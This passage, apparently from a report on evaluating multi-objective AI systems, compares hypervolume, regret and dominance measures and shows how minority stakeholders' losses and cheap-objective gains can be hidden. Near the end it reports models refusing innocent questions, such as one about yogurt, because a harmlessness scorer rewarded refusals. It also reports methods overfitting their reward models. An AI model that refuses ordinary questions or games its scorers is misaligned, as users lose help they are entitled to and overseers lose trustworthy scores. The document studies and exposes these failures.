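Removing the private setting lowers A's hypervolume by 0.16, while G's extra privacy adds a strip 1.0 wide and 0.2 high, or 0.20. The strip is wider than the lost area because G is much more helpful than the private setting. A setting that does badly on objectives its users don't care about therefore adds little hypervolume. If A's private setting scored 0.05 on helpfulness instead of 0.2, it would contribute only 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, although the minority would still get a utility of 0.905 from it. Moving the reference point below about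 −0.07 on helpfulness would put A ahead of G.

Pareto dominance doesn't reveal the failure, because most ordinary updates also produce incomparable systems. The additive epsilon indicator is more informative, because A would have to improve by only 0.2 on every objective to match or beat G on all of them, while G would have to improve by 0.6 to do the same against A.

Average regret misses the loss because the minority is small. The earlier comparison between B and C shows how small it has to be. If the minority's share is s, C's average regret is 0.64s and B's is 0.09(1 − s) + 0.31s. C has the lower average when

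0.64s < 0.09 + 0.22s, or s < 0.09/0.42 ≈ 0.21.

C therefore has the lower average regret whenever the minority makes up less than about 21 percent of stakeholders. In general, if each majority member gains g from a change and each minority member loses l, average regret falls when the minority's share s is less than g/(g + l). For the move from A to G, the threshold is 0.06/0.52, or about 11.5 percent.

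If a minority is small enough, its losses cannot change the verdict, however large they are. Utility runs from 0 to 1, so nobody can lose more than 1. If the minority's share is below 0.09/1.09, or about 8 percent, a gain of 0.09 for the majority outweighs even a fall from 1 to 0 for the minority.

An average over an even sweep of weights would have caught this failure. Over 11 weightings, the average falls from 0.82 for A to 0.70 for G, because the sweep gives privacy-minded users far more than a tenth of the total. It would also exaggerate the harm to the whole population.

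### Averaging the weights before scoring

Averaging everyone's weights first makes G look even better. The average weights are (0.64, 0.36), which give A a utility of 0.712 and G a utility of 0.784. A's regret is then 0.072 and G's is zero. The averaged weights describe one imaginary user, who can use only one of A's settings, so the calculation leaves out A's advantage of suiting two different groups.

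Averaging the regrets instead keeps each group's own benchmark. If group k has a share pₖ of the stakeholders, then

Σ pₖ max over y of uₖ(y) ≥ max over y of Σ pₖ uₖ(y).

The left side is the average utility when each group gets its favourite option, and the right side is the highest average utility when everyone gets the same option. In the example, these are 0.83 and 0.784, so stakeholders lose 0.046 on average by sharing one behaviour. This loss is zero only if some option is best for every group. Scoring with averaged weights, as in the transplant comparison by Zilberstein and colleagues, leaves it out.

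Combining annotators' labels before scoring also hides disagreement. Suppose two of three annotators call a message offensive and the third calls it hateful. A classifier that matches the majority vote scores 100 percent against the combined label but agrees with only two thirds of the annotators. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) cites work by Gordon and colleagues, who found that standard metrics overstate performance on subjective tasks for this reason.

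### Groups that nobody surveyed

An evaluator can't calculate regret for a group without recorded weights, so that group cannot raise the average or worst-case regret. If the evaluator had surveyed only the majority, G's worst-case regret would be 0 and A's would be 0.06, so even the measure that revealed the failure would favour G.

Random sampling often misses small groups. A random sample of 26 people, the number in the heart study, has about a 26 percent chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 5 percent of the population. Other groups are missing because the evaluator never thought of them as stakeholders. Burke and colleagues note that typical datasets for recommender systems contain little or no information about anyone but the people who receive the recommendations, so an evaluator who wants to know how songwriters or concert venues fare will usually have to collect more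 data. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists sampling among the field's persistent problems and argues that evaluators should state whose judgements define success, whether those of the whole population, a country or a particular subgroup.

The scores still limit how much an unsurveyed group could lose. Across all possible linear weights, A's regret peaks at 0.1, for someone who weights the objectives equally, and G's peaks at 0.6, for someone who cares only about privacy. The evaluator can give the missing group its own row with these ranges, so that readers don't mistake a blank for a zero. These limits hold only if the table includes the objectives that matter to the group.

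### Judges that choose their own weights

In some evaluations, a language model gives one overall score to an answer that affects several people, without stated weights for each person. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how stable such scores are. The researchers took 60 travel plans for groups of two to eight people and made 55 new versions of each, changing the wording, layout or order but not the itinerary or how well it met each traveller's needs. Three language models then scored every version from 1 to 10.

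One plan was for a photographer, a traveller with limited mobility and a traveller with little time. Changing the order in which the plan discussed them raised the score Gemini-3-Flash gave it from 3.5 to 5.5. Chance can't explain the change, because the model always gave identical texts identical scores in this test. For medium and good plans, the score variance between versions was nearly twice as large with eight travellers as with two.

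To look for a cause, the researchers had the judge report a weight and a satisfaction score for each traveller. In one plan, the five travellers' satisfaction scores were 8, 8, 1, 2 and 6. The judge gave the two least satisfied travellers 0.60 of the total weight in one version, compared with an average of 0.48 across all versions. This shift lowered the overall score by 0.69. If all five had been equally satisfied, changing the weights would not have affected the score. Unstable weights therefore change the score most when a plan serves some people much worse than others.

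However, changing weights accounted for only 2 to 7 percent of the variance in scores, and most of the rest came from the satisfaction estimates.

The proposed remedy is to fix the weights from the travellers' request before the judge sees any plan, then score each traveller separately. Travellers whose needs are harder to meet get more weight. In an invented example, three travellers have satisfaction scores of 0.40, 0.95 and 0.80. The plan scores 0.72 with equal weights, but 0.55 if the first traveller, who has the most requirements, gets two thirds of the weight.

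With weights fixed in this way, the variance was 18 percent larger for eight travellers than for two. The increase was 58 percent when the judge chose the weights and 20 percent with equal weights. Fixing the weights seems to matter more for stability than which weights the evaluator picks.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues also trained a travel-planning model on scores from different kinds of judge, and tested the results on 650 new tasks.

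| Source of the training reward | Group utility | Group fairness |
|---|---|---|
| None (model before this training) | 6.17 | 48.11 |
| One overall score | 6.50 | 46.42 |
| Scores on fixed quality criteria | 6.31 | 46.61 |
| Checklist | 6.28 | 46.23 |
| Fixed weights, each traveller scored separately | 7.07 | 49.82 |

Training with each of the three ordinary judges raised the model's utility but lowered its fairness. A developer who tracked only utility would have seen three improvements. The fixed-weight method raised both scores, but it also used tools to check facts in the plans, so the weights may not account for all of the improvement. The experiment covers only travel planning.

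### When priorities change but the balance does not

A single measure of balance can miss a complete change in whose claims come first. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) compared versions of Llama-3.1-8B from before and after instruction and alignment training. Each version produced 400 rankings of the claims of shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability across eight business decisions, such as how to cut costs.

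Before the training, the model put shareholders first 69 percent of the time and customers 8 percent. Afterwards, the figures were 28 and 42 percent. Park also turned the rankings into shares of priority, with five points for first place and one for last, and added up how far the five average shares were from an equal 0.2. The highest possible total is 0.4, which the model would reach if it gave the same ranking every time. The total barely changed, from 0.316 to 0.300, so both versions were far from balanced, although they favoured different groups.

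An evaluator who checked only the imbalance would conclude that training had made almost no difference, but shareholders and customers would probably disagree. However, the comparison covers one small model, and a ranking in a generic scenario shows which claim the model puts first but doesn't measure how its advice would affect anyone.

### Small groups in preference training

Developers often train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, so groups that supply few choices may have little influence. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) examined this in *MixDPO* using two datasets of real people's choices. They trained a small Llama model and measured its margin, meaning how much more likely it made a person's preferred answer than the rejected one. Education groups with few annotators tended to have smaller margins than the overall average.

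Whether such a failure is visible depends partly on how the evaluator averages the results. If 90 comparisons from one group have a margin of 1.0 and 10 from a smaller group have a margin of 0.2, the average over comparisons is 0.92, while the average over groups is 0.60. Imai and colleagues tested the model on 425 examples from each collection, so the figures for the smallest groups must be noisy. But noise alone should put small groups above the average about as often as below it.

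Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) offer weaker evidence from 60 simulated raters in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*. One reward model trained on everyone's choices agreed with the best-served group 56.2 percent of the time and with the other two groups 41.2 and 40.3 percent of the time. They call the best-served group the majority, but all three groups had 20 raters. Overall agreement was also worse than a coin toss, at 46.9 percent, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of group size.

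The training algorithm can add to the problem. In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) point out that some preferences are harder to satisfy and so earn lower rewards. In their illustration, the average reward is 0.8 for majority users' answers and 0.3 for minority users' answers. If the algorithm compares every answer with one shared average, a minority user's answer with a reward of 0.4 counts as a failure, although it is better than that user normally gets. Their method compares each answer with past rewards for the same preference group. On a film recommendation task with four options, it raised overall accuracy from 63.79 to 65.77 percent, but this figure does not show which groups gained.

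Training a model for the worst-served group does not fully solve the problem either. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated an experiment in which a majority wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones. MaxMin-RLHF, the existing method, trains a separate reward model for each group and then optimizes for the group with the lowest reward. Its results came close to parity only once the minority made up about 20 percent of the population.

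A minority group's reward model is less accurate mainly because the group supplies less data. The error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons. A minority of one in ten supplies a ninth as many as the majority, so its error is about three times as large. Mukherjee and colleagues reduce the error by learning what the groups have in common from everyone's data. Evaluators have the same difficulty when they measure regret, because a small group's weights may come from only a few people. Worst-case regret needs an error range for each group, because otherwise the group that looks worst may be the one with the least data.

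### Checks that reveal the loss

The first check is a table of the scores each group actually receives, with a row for each group and a column for each objective, like the one for A and G. Some groups also need columns of their own. For a music service, Burke and colleagues suggest ratings and reviews for listeners, exposure and royalties for artists, and ticket sales for concert venues.

If there are too many groups for a table, the evaluator can report the average and the worst result side by side. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) does this for users of competing AI models. Its measure of how poorly a model covers the worst-served user ranged from about 7 to more than 10,000 across individual models. Many models gave almost no weight to at least one group.

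A second check is to set a minimum utility for each group. If the minimums are 0.7 for the majority and 0.5 for the minority, A meets both and G fails the second, despite G's higher average. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes the same problem when choosing whose feedback to collect on a limited budget. Maximising average utility can leave some groups below their minimums even when the budget could have met them all. Giving those groups more weight can correct this. In the invented example, a weight of about 1.2 for each minority stakeholder is enough to put A ahead of G.

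The minimum has to apply to each group separately. A minimum of 0.3 for average privacy would reject A, at 0.28, and accept G, at 0.40.

A third check is *worst-tenth regret*, the average regret of the tenth of stakeholders with the highest regret. It is 0.06 for A and 0.46 for G, the same as worst-case regret, because the minority is exactly a tenth of the population. If the minority were 5 percent of the population, half of G's worst tenth would have a regret of 0.46 and the other half would have none, for an average of 0.23. Below about 1.3 percent, G would have lower worst-tenth regret than A. The measure therefore accounts for group size but can still hide high regret in very small groups.

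### Extreme and insincere stakeholders

Critics of worst-case measures can object that one person with unusual views may decide the result for everyone. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) connects the choice between average and worst-case regret to an older debate in ethics. The economist John Harsanyi defended adding up everyone's welfare, while the philosopher John Rawls gave priority to the worst off. No calculation can settle that debate, but some features of regret make the objection less serious.

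Regret includes only what an available system could have provided, so a person no system can please may have little or no regret. With linear weights, regret also cannot exceed the additive epsilon margin the system needs to cover its rivals, however strongly the person feels.

People who misreport their weights are a harder problem. Suppose 100 people must share either B or C. Most have weights of (0.7, 0.3) and would have a regret of 0.09 with B. A few have weights of (0.5, 0.5) and would have a regret of 0.05 with C. C therefore has the lower worst-case regret. If one of these few pretends to care only about privacy, that person's apparent regret with C rises to 0.4, and B now appears to have the lower worst-case regret. Changing the result takes three such false claims under worst-tenth regret and 19 under average regret.

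Validation questions would not expose the lie, because someone who consistently answers as if only privacy mattered would pass them. Burke and colleagues mention a similar problem on recommendation platforms, where suppliers sometimes misrepresent their items to gain an advantage. They consider it an open question how a platform can share evaluation results with suppliers without helping them do this.

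People have less reason to lie about their preferences when a system can treat each person differently. A majority user who told System A that only privacy mattered would get the private setting, which would give them a utility of 0.44 instead of 0.76. Shared decisions such as heart allocation don't penalize lying in this way. For these decisions, the evaluator can treat a high worst-case regret as a reason to investigate, by finding out how many people report the loss, asking them why, and checking whether the ranking changes without their answers.

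## Finding a score raised through the cheapest objective

A developer judged by one total has an incentive to improve whichever objective raises that total with the least effort. This *cheapest objective* may matter little to stakeholders. Suppose an evaluator scores an assistant on helpfulness, privacy and tone. Its developer can make it sound friendlier in a week, while protecting private data better would take months. The friendlier version also discusses the contents of the user's files more freely, so its privacy score falls. Nine in ten stakeholders weight helpfulness, privacy and tone at (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and one in ten weights them at (0.1, 0.8, 0.1).

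| Version | Helpfulness | Privacy | Tone | Hypervolume from zero | Majority's utility | Minority's utility | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.636 |
| New | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.679 |

Both totals rise even though privacy has fallen by a third. Easy improvements are not a problem in themselves. If the developer could raise tone to 1.0 and keep privacy at 0.6, everyone would gain, and it would make sense to do that first. The total is misleading when an easy gain hides a loss elsewhere, or when a score rises without the quality it is supposed to measure improving.

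### What each objective adds to hypervolume

For a system with one operating point, hypervolume is a product:

HV = (s₁ − r₁)(s₂ − r₂) … (sₘ − rₘ),

where sᵢ is the score on objective i and rᵢ is the reference value. If the other scores stay fixed, raising objective i adds

HV / (sᵢ − rᵢ)

per unit. For the old version, that is 0.30 for helpfulness, 0.35 for privacy and 0.42 for tone. The objective closest to its reference value earns the most, so hypervolume favours whichever objective is lagging. In the new version, privacy lags and earns 0.70 per unit, which gives the developer some reason to repair it.

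Hypervolume rises most per unit of improvement on the objective with the smallest sᵢ − rᵢ, but another objective may be the better choice if it takes less effort to improve. If raising objective i by one unit takes cᵢ units of effort, each unit of effort adds HV / (cᵢ(sᵢ − rᵢ)), so the developer should work on the objective with the smallest cᵢ(sᵢ − rᵢ). Take a system at (0.7, 0.4, 0.8), where the second score is privacy and the third is tone. Hypervolume rises by 0.56 per unit of privacy and 0.28 per unit of tone, but improving privacy by 0.01 takes five days' work, while the same improvement in tone takes one. Ten days' work therefore raises privacy by 0.02, which adds about 0.011 to the hypervolume, or tone by 0.10, which adds 0.028.

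With constant costs and no ceilings on scores, a developer starting from the reference point maximizes hypervolume by spending equally on every objective. If helpfulness and privacy each cost five times as much to improve as tone, tone ends up five times as far above its reference value as privacy, whatever the stakeholders want. A weighted average gives even less protection against this, because the developer maximizes it by putting the whole budget into the objective with the highest ratio of weight to cost until its score can rise no further. With the average weights here (0.55 for helpfulness, 0.26 for privacy and 0.19 for tone) and the same costs, the developer would work on tone first and privacy last, although tone has the lowest weight.

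The same formula shows how much privacy a developer can trade for tone and still raise the score. At the old version's scores, giving up 0.01 of privacy raises hypervolume if tone improves by more than about 0.008. It raises average utility if tone improves by more than about 0.014, but a minority stakeholder would want an improvement of 0.08. The new version gained 0.025 of tone for every 0.01 of privacy it lost.

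### Cheap moves under dominance and regret

Pareto dominance doesn't combine scores into a total, but a developer can still look for the easiest way to get a system onto the front. System D, at (0.55, 0.55), is off the front because B scores (0.7, 0.6). To get back on, D needs slightly more than 0.15 of extra helpfulness or slightly more than 0.05 of extra privacy. The developer may also be able to leave D unchanged and add an objective. If D scores 0.01 better than B on tone, adding a tone column to the table puts D on the front.

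An evaluator can detect this by removing one objective at a time and sorting the points again. D drops off the front when the evaluator removes tone. That alone doesn't prove that tone was included to make D look better, because B also drops off when the evaluator removes privacy. The test shows which objective each system's place depends on, and stakeholders can say whether that objective matters to them.

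Regret depends on the weights, the scales and the benchmark, and a developer may be able to influence all of them. With both versions in the pool, the new one leaves the minority with a regret of 0.11. The developer can make this figure disappear without changing the assistant:

- If the developer withdraws the old version before the comparison, the benchmark falls and the regret becomes zero.
- If privacy-minded users leave after the update, a survey of current users will record only the majority's weights.
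- Suppose the developer rescales tone so that 0.5 to 1.0 becomes 0 to 1, and averages the privacy score with a second test that neither version ever fails. The privacy scores become 0.8 and 0.7. With the minority's stated weights unchanged, the old version is worth 0.71 to them and the new one 0.73.

Each of these could happen innocently. For example, a developer may retire an old version because it is expensive to run. The evaluator should therefore keep earlier versions in the pool, survey people who have stopped using the system, and ask for new weights whenever a scale changes.

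### Unequal progress in training

Training can favour an easy objective even when nobody intends it. In *APEX*, an image generator trained with equal weights on four objectives improved mainly at producing legible text. Its text score rose from 0.59 to 0.88, close to the 0.92 of a model trained on text alone. Its beauty score rose only from 5.39 to 5.51, while another model reached 5.92.

The paper calls the cause *variance hijacking*. The training algorithm, GRPO, generates a group of images for each prompt, adds up each image's weighted rewards, and reinforces the images that beat the group's average. If text scores vary widely within the group and beauty scores barely vary, the text scores determine which images beat the average, even with equal weights. The beauty score stayed flat after the text score had levelled off. The paper proposes putting each objective's rewards on a common scale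 within the group before adding them up.

The training data may also have contributed. The researchers trained on prompts that asked for a sign with particular words on it, so that there would be enough data for the text objective. They trained each model only once, so the size of the imbalance is uncertain.

Lee and colleagues describe a similar problem in MO-ODPO, a method that compares two answers and labels the one with the higher weighted total reward as preferred. Unless the rewards share a scale, the reward that varies most determines the label.

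Objectives can also differ in how quickly a model learns them. Lu and colleagues found that their mathematics model soon learned to write shorter solutions but improved its accuracy slowly. Equal weights keep directing training towards brevity after the model has made most of the possible gain. One of their methods, which adjusts the weights during training, quickly cut the weight on brevity to about 0.2 while the weight on accuracy kept growing.

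### Training on hypervolume itself

Another of their methods rewards increases in hypervolume directly. After each training step, it measures how much the latest model adds to the hypervolume of the models kept so far. It then multiplies the rewards in the next step by

0.5 + 1.5 × tanh(gain in hypervolume),

where tanh is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1 as the gain grows. The multiplier is 0.5 when the model adds nothing and can approach 2. Lu and colleagues measure the gain on validation problems and report results on separate test problems.

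The multiplier is the same for every answer in a step, so it strengthens whatever the fixed weights already reward and doesn't steer training towards a neglected objective. It should have no effect in standard GRPO, which divides each group's rewards by their spread. Yet one of the method's four clear wins over fixed weights came under GRPO, so chance differences between training runs may be large enough to produce such a win.

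Larger hypervolume bonuses did not reliably produce better models. Under the REINFORCE algorithm, the bonuses were highest with balanced weights. The model trained with those weights wrote shorter solutions than the one trained without bonuses, but it was less accurate (0.788 versus 0.798) and less clear (0.978 versus 0.994). Lu and colleagues suggest that large bonuses made the updates too aggressive. The method also saved little training. Out of 60 to 70 steps, it reached its front 2.5 steps sooner than fixed weights under GRPO, but 1.7 and 1.4 steps later under the other two algorithms.

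Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, make hypervolume the training objective itself. Their method, HaM, trains several versions of a language model together, usually five, with most of their parameters in common. For two versions with scores (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂), it maximises the area of two overlapping rectangles:

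a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ − min(a₁, a₂) × min(b₁, b₂).

The subtracted term is the overlap, so the versions gain by differing from each other. The formula scores each version on a fixed collection of answers, not on the model's own. Each score measures how probable the version makes those answers, with more credit for answers that a reward model rates highly on the objective. An adjustable constant sets the scale's zero and so acts as the reference point.

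The researchers compared HaM with Rewards-in-Context and with models trained on fixed weights, using four combinations of objectives and three training set-ups. HaM's front dominated both rivals' fronts in six of the 12 comparisons. That is a respectable result, and dominance is a better test here than hypervolume because HaM was built to increase hypervolume. However, each point on these fronts is one version's score on one cluster of similar prompts, out of 200 prompts in total. A version can therefore reach the front by scoring well on the cluster where high scores are easiest to get, even if it does poorly on the others. The same reward models also appear to have supplied both the training rewards and the test scores.

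Once a developer has trained on hypervolume, a high hypervolume mostly shows that the training worked. It is still useful evidence if the evaluator measures it on new prompts with different scorers, since the training could not fit those directly. Even then, it cannot show whether the hidden weights in hypervolume suit the stakeholders, because training and the test use the same weights. Regret calculated from stated weights is a more independent check.

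### Scorers that training has not used

Lee and colleagues tested whether their results depended on the reward models used in training. They took the answers that each method had already produced for harmlessness and helpfulness and rescored them with reward models that none of the methods had trained on. Because the answers stayed the same, any change in the results came from the new reward models. MAESTRO remained ahead, but the Rewards-in-Context front collapsed on both sets of prompts.

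Lee and colleagues infer that Rewards-in-Context had fitted those particular reward models more than the qualities the models were meant to measure. This is plausible because the method learns by imitating answers labelled with the reward models' scores. But Rewards-in-Context already had the lowest hypervolume of the five methods in their main results for this pair of objectives, so the new scorers made a weak result worse. Because the comparison appears only in charts, the size of the drop is hard to judge.

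The re-scoring also exposed a flaw that affected every method. When the weights favoured harmlessness, models trained on Anthropic's conversations refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The original harmlessness model rewarded these refusals, but the new one penalised them. Refusing everything is an easy way to look harmless, since the model doesn't have to tell dangerous questions from safe ones. Comparing the methods with the original scorer could not have revealed the problem, because the refusals raised every method's score.

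The flaw did not show up on BeaverTails, a second set of prompts whose questions really are harmful and should be refused, so an evaluator who used only those prompts would have missed it. A test of harmlessness therefore needs plenty of safe questions.

Some objectives may be easier to exploit than others. Lee and colleagues measure humour with a classifier that, by their own description, tends to score brief, casual replies higher than long explanations. A model could therefore raise its humour score just by writing less. They re-scored only harmlessness and helpfulness, so their test doesn't show how much of the humour was real.

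New scorers can make the same mistakes as the old ones, especially if both were trained on similar data. When they disagree, either could be wrong, so people should rate a sample of the disputed answers. Re-scoring also can't detect when a score was raised through the objective that was easiest to improve, if the improvement is real. In the three-objective example, the assistant's tone did improve and its privacy did get worse, and an accurate new scorer would confirm both.

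### Reference points and scales chosen in advance

Watanabe shows that a badly placed reference point can make hypervolume much more sensitive to one objective than to another. In his example, a search minimises two errors, each with a reference value of 1.1. The first error never exceeds 0.00001, while the second ranges from 0 to 1. Reaching the best 1 percent on the first error leaves hypervolume almost unchanged, but reaching the best 1 percent on the second makes it 10.9 times what the worst result would give. The search can therefore inflate hypervolume by reducing the second error alone.

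Watanabe concludes that the reference point should be close to the worst results. With a reference value of 0.000011 for the first error, the two improvements would be worth the same.

When serious failures are rare, a small improvement in tone can raise an AI system's hypervolume more than a large reduction in those failures. Suppose an assistant leaks private data in 2 percent of conversations, which gives it a privacy score of 0.98, and has a tone score of 0.50. With both reference values at zero, halving the leaks raises hypervolume by 1 percent, while raising tone to 0.51 raises it by 2 percent. If the reference value for privacy is 0.95 instead, halving the leaks raises hypervolume by a third.

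In the three-objective example, the new version has the higher hypervolume only if the reference value for privacy is below 0.2. At 0.3, hypervolume falls from 0.105 for the old version to 0.07 for the new one. A developer who can choose the reference point after seeing the scores can therefore choose which version has the higher hypervolume. Lee and colleagues calculate their reference point from the lowest scores of all the methods they tested, so they could not have fixed it in advance.

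Publishing the reference point and the scales before anyone submits a system prevents later adjustments, but the original choices may still be poor. It also lets developers see which improvements will raise their scores most.

### Breaking down the gain

When each system has one operating point, the ratio of two hypervolumes is the product of the ratios for each objective. From the old version to the new one, these ratios are 1 for helpfulness, 0.67 for privacy and 2 for tone, which multiply to 1.33. The change in average utility is the sum of 0 from helpfulness, −0.052 from privacy and +0.095 from tone, or +0.043. Both breakdowns clearly show the loss of privacy.

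The same method explains the eleven-fold lead in hypervolume that *APEX* reports for its adaptive training over equal weights:

| Objective | Gain with equal weights | Gain with adaptive training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legible text | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Predicted human preference | 0.90 | 1.31 | 1.46 |
| Freedom from defects | 0.17 | 0.35 | 2.06 |
| Beauty | 0.12 | 0.53 | 4.42 |

The largest ratio is for beauty, where the two models differ by only 0.41 points on a scale of about ten. It is large because the model with equal weights had improved so little. Adaptive training produced less legible text (first row), so the paper is wrong to describe its lead as Pareto dominance.

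Hypervolume doesn't split into separate factors when a system has several operating points, so the evaluator can publish the change in each group's scores. Neither breakdown shows a change within one objective. For example, a privacy score could stay the same while the assistant leaks fewer phone numbers and more medical records.

### Limiting the credit for one objective

An evaluator can also cap the credit for an objective at the level where stakeholders say further improvement hardly matters. With a cap of 0.6 on tone, the new version's hypervolume is 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.168, below the old version's 0.21, and its average utility is 0.603, below the old version's 0.636. With a cap of 0.8, the new version would still score higher on both measures.

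A cap on the tone score limits how much tone can make up for lost privacy, while a minimum level for privacy limits the loss directly. The cap gives no credit for real improvements in tone above 0.6, even if some stakeholders value them, so two systems can tie although one dominates the other. Below the cap, a developer can still trade privacy for tone. Once tone reaches 0.6, the developer has a reason to move on to the next-easiest objective to improve, which may not be privacy.
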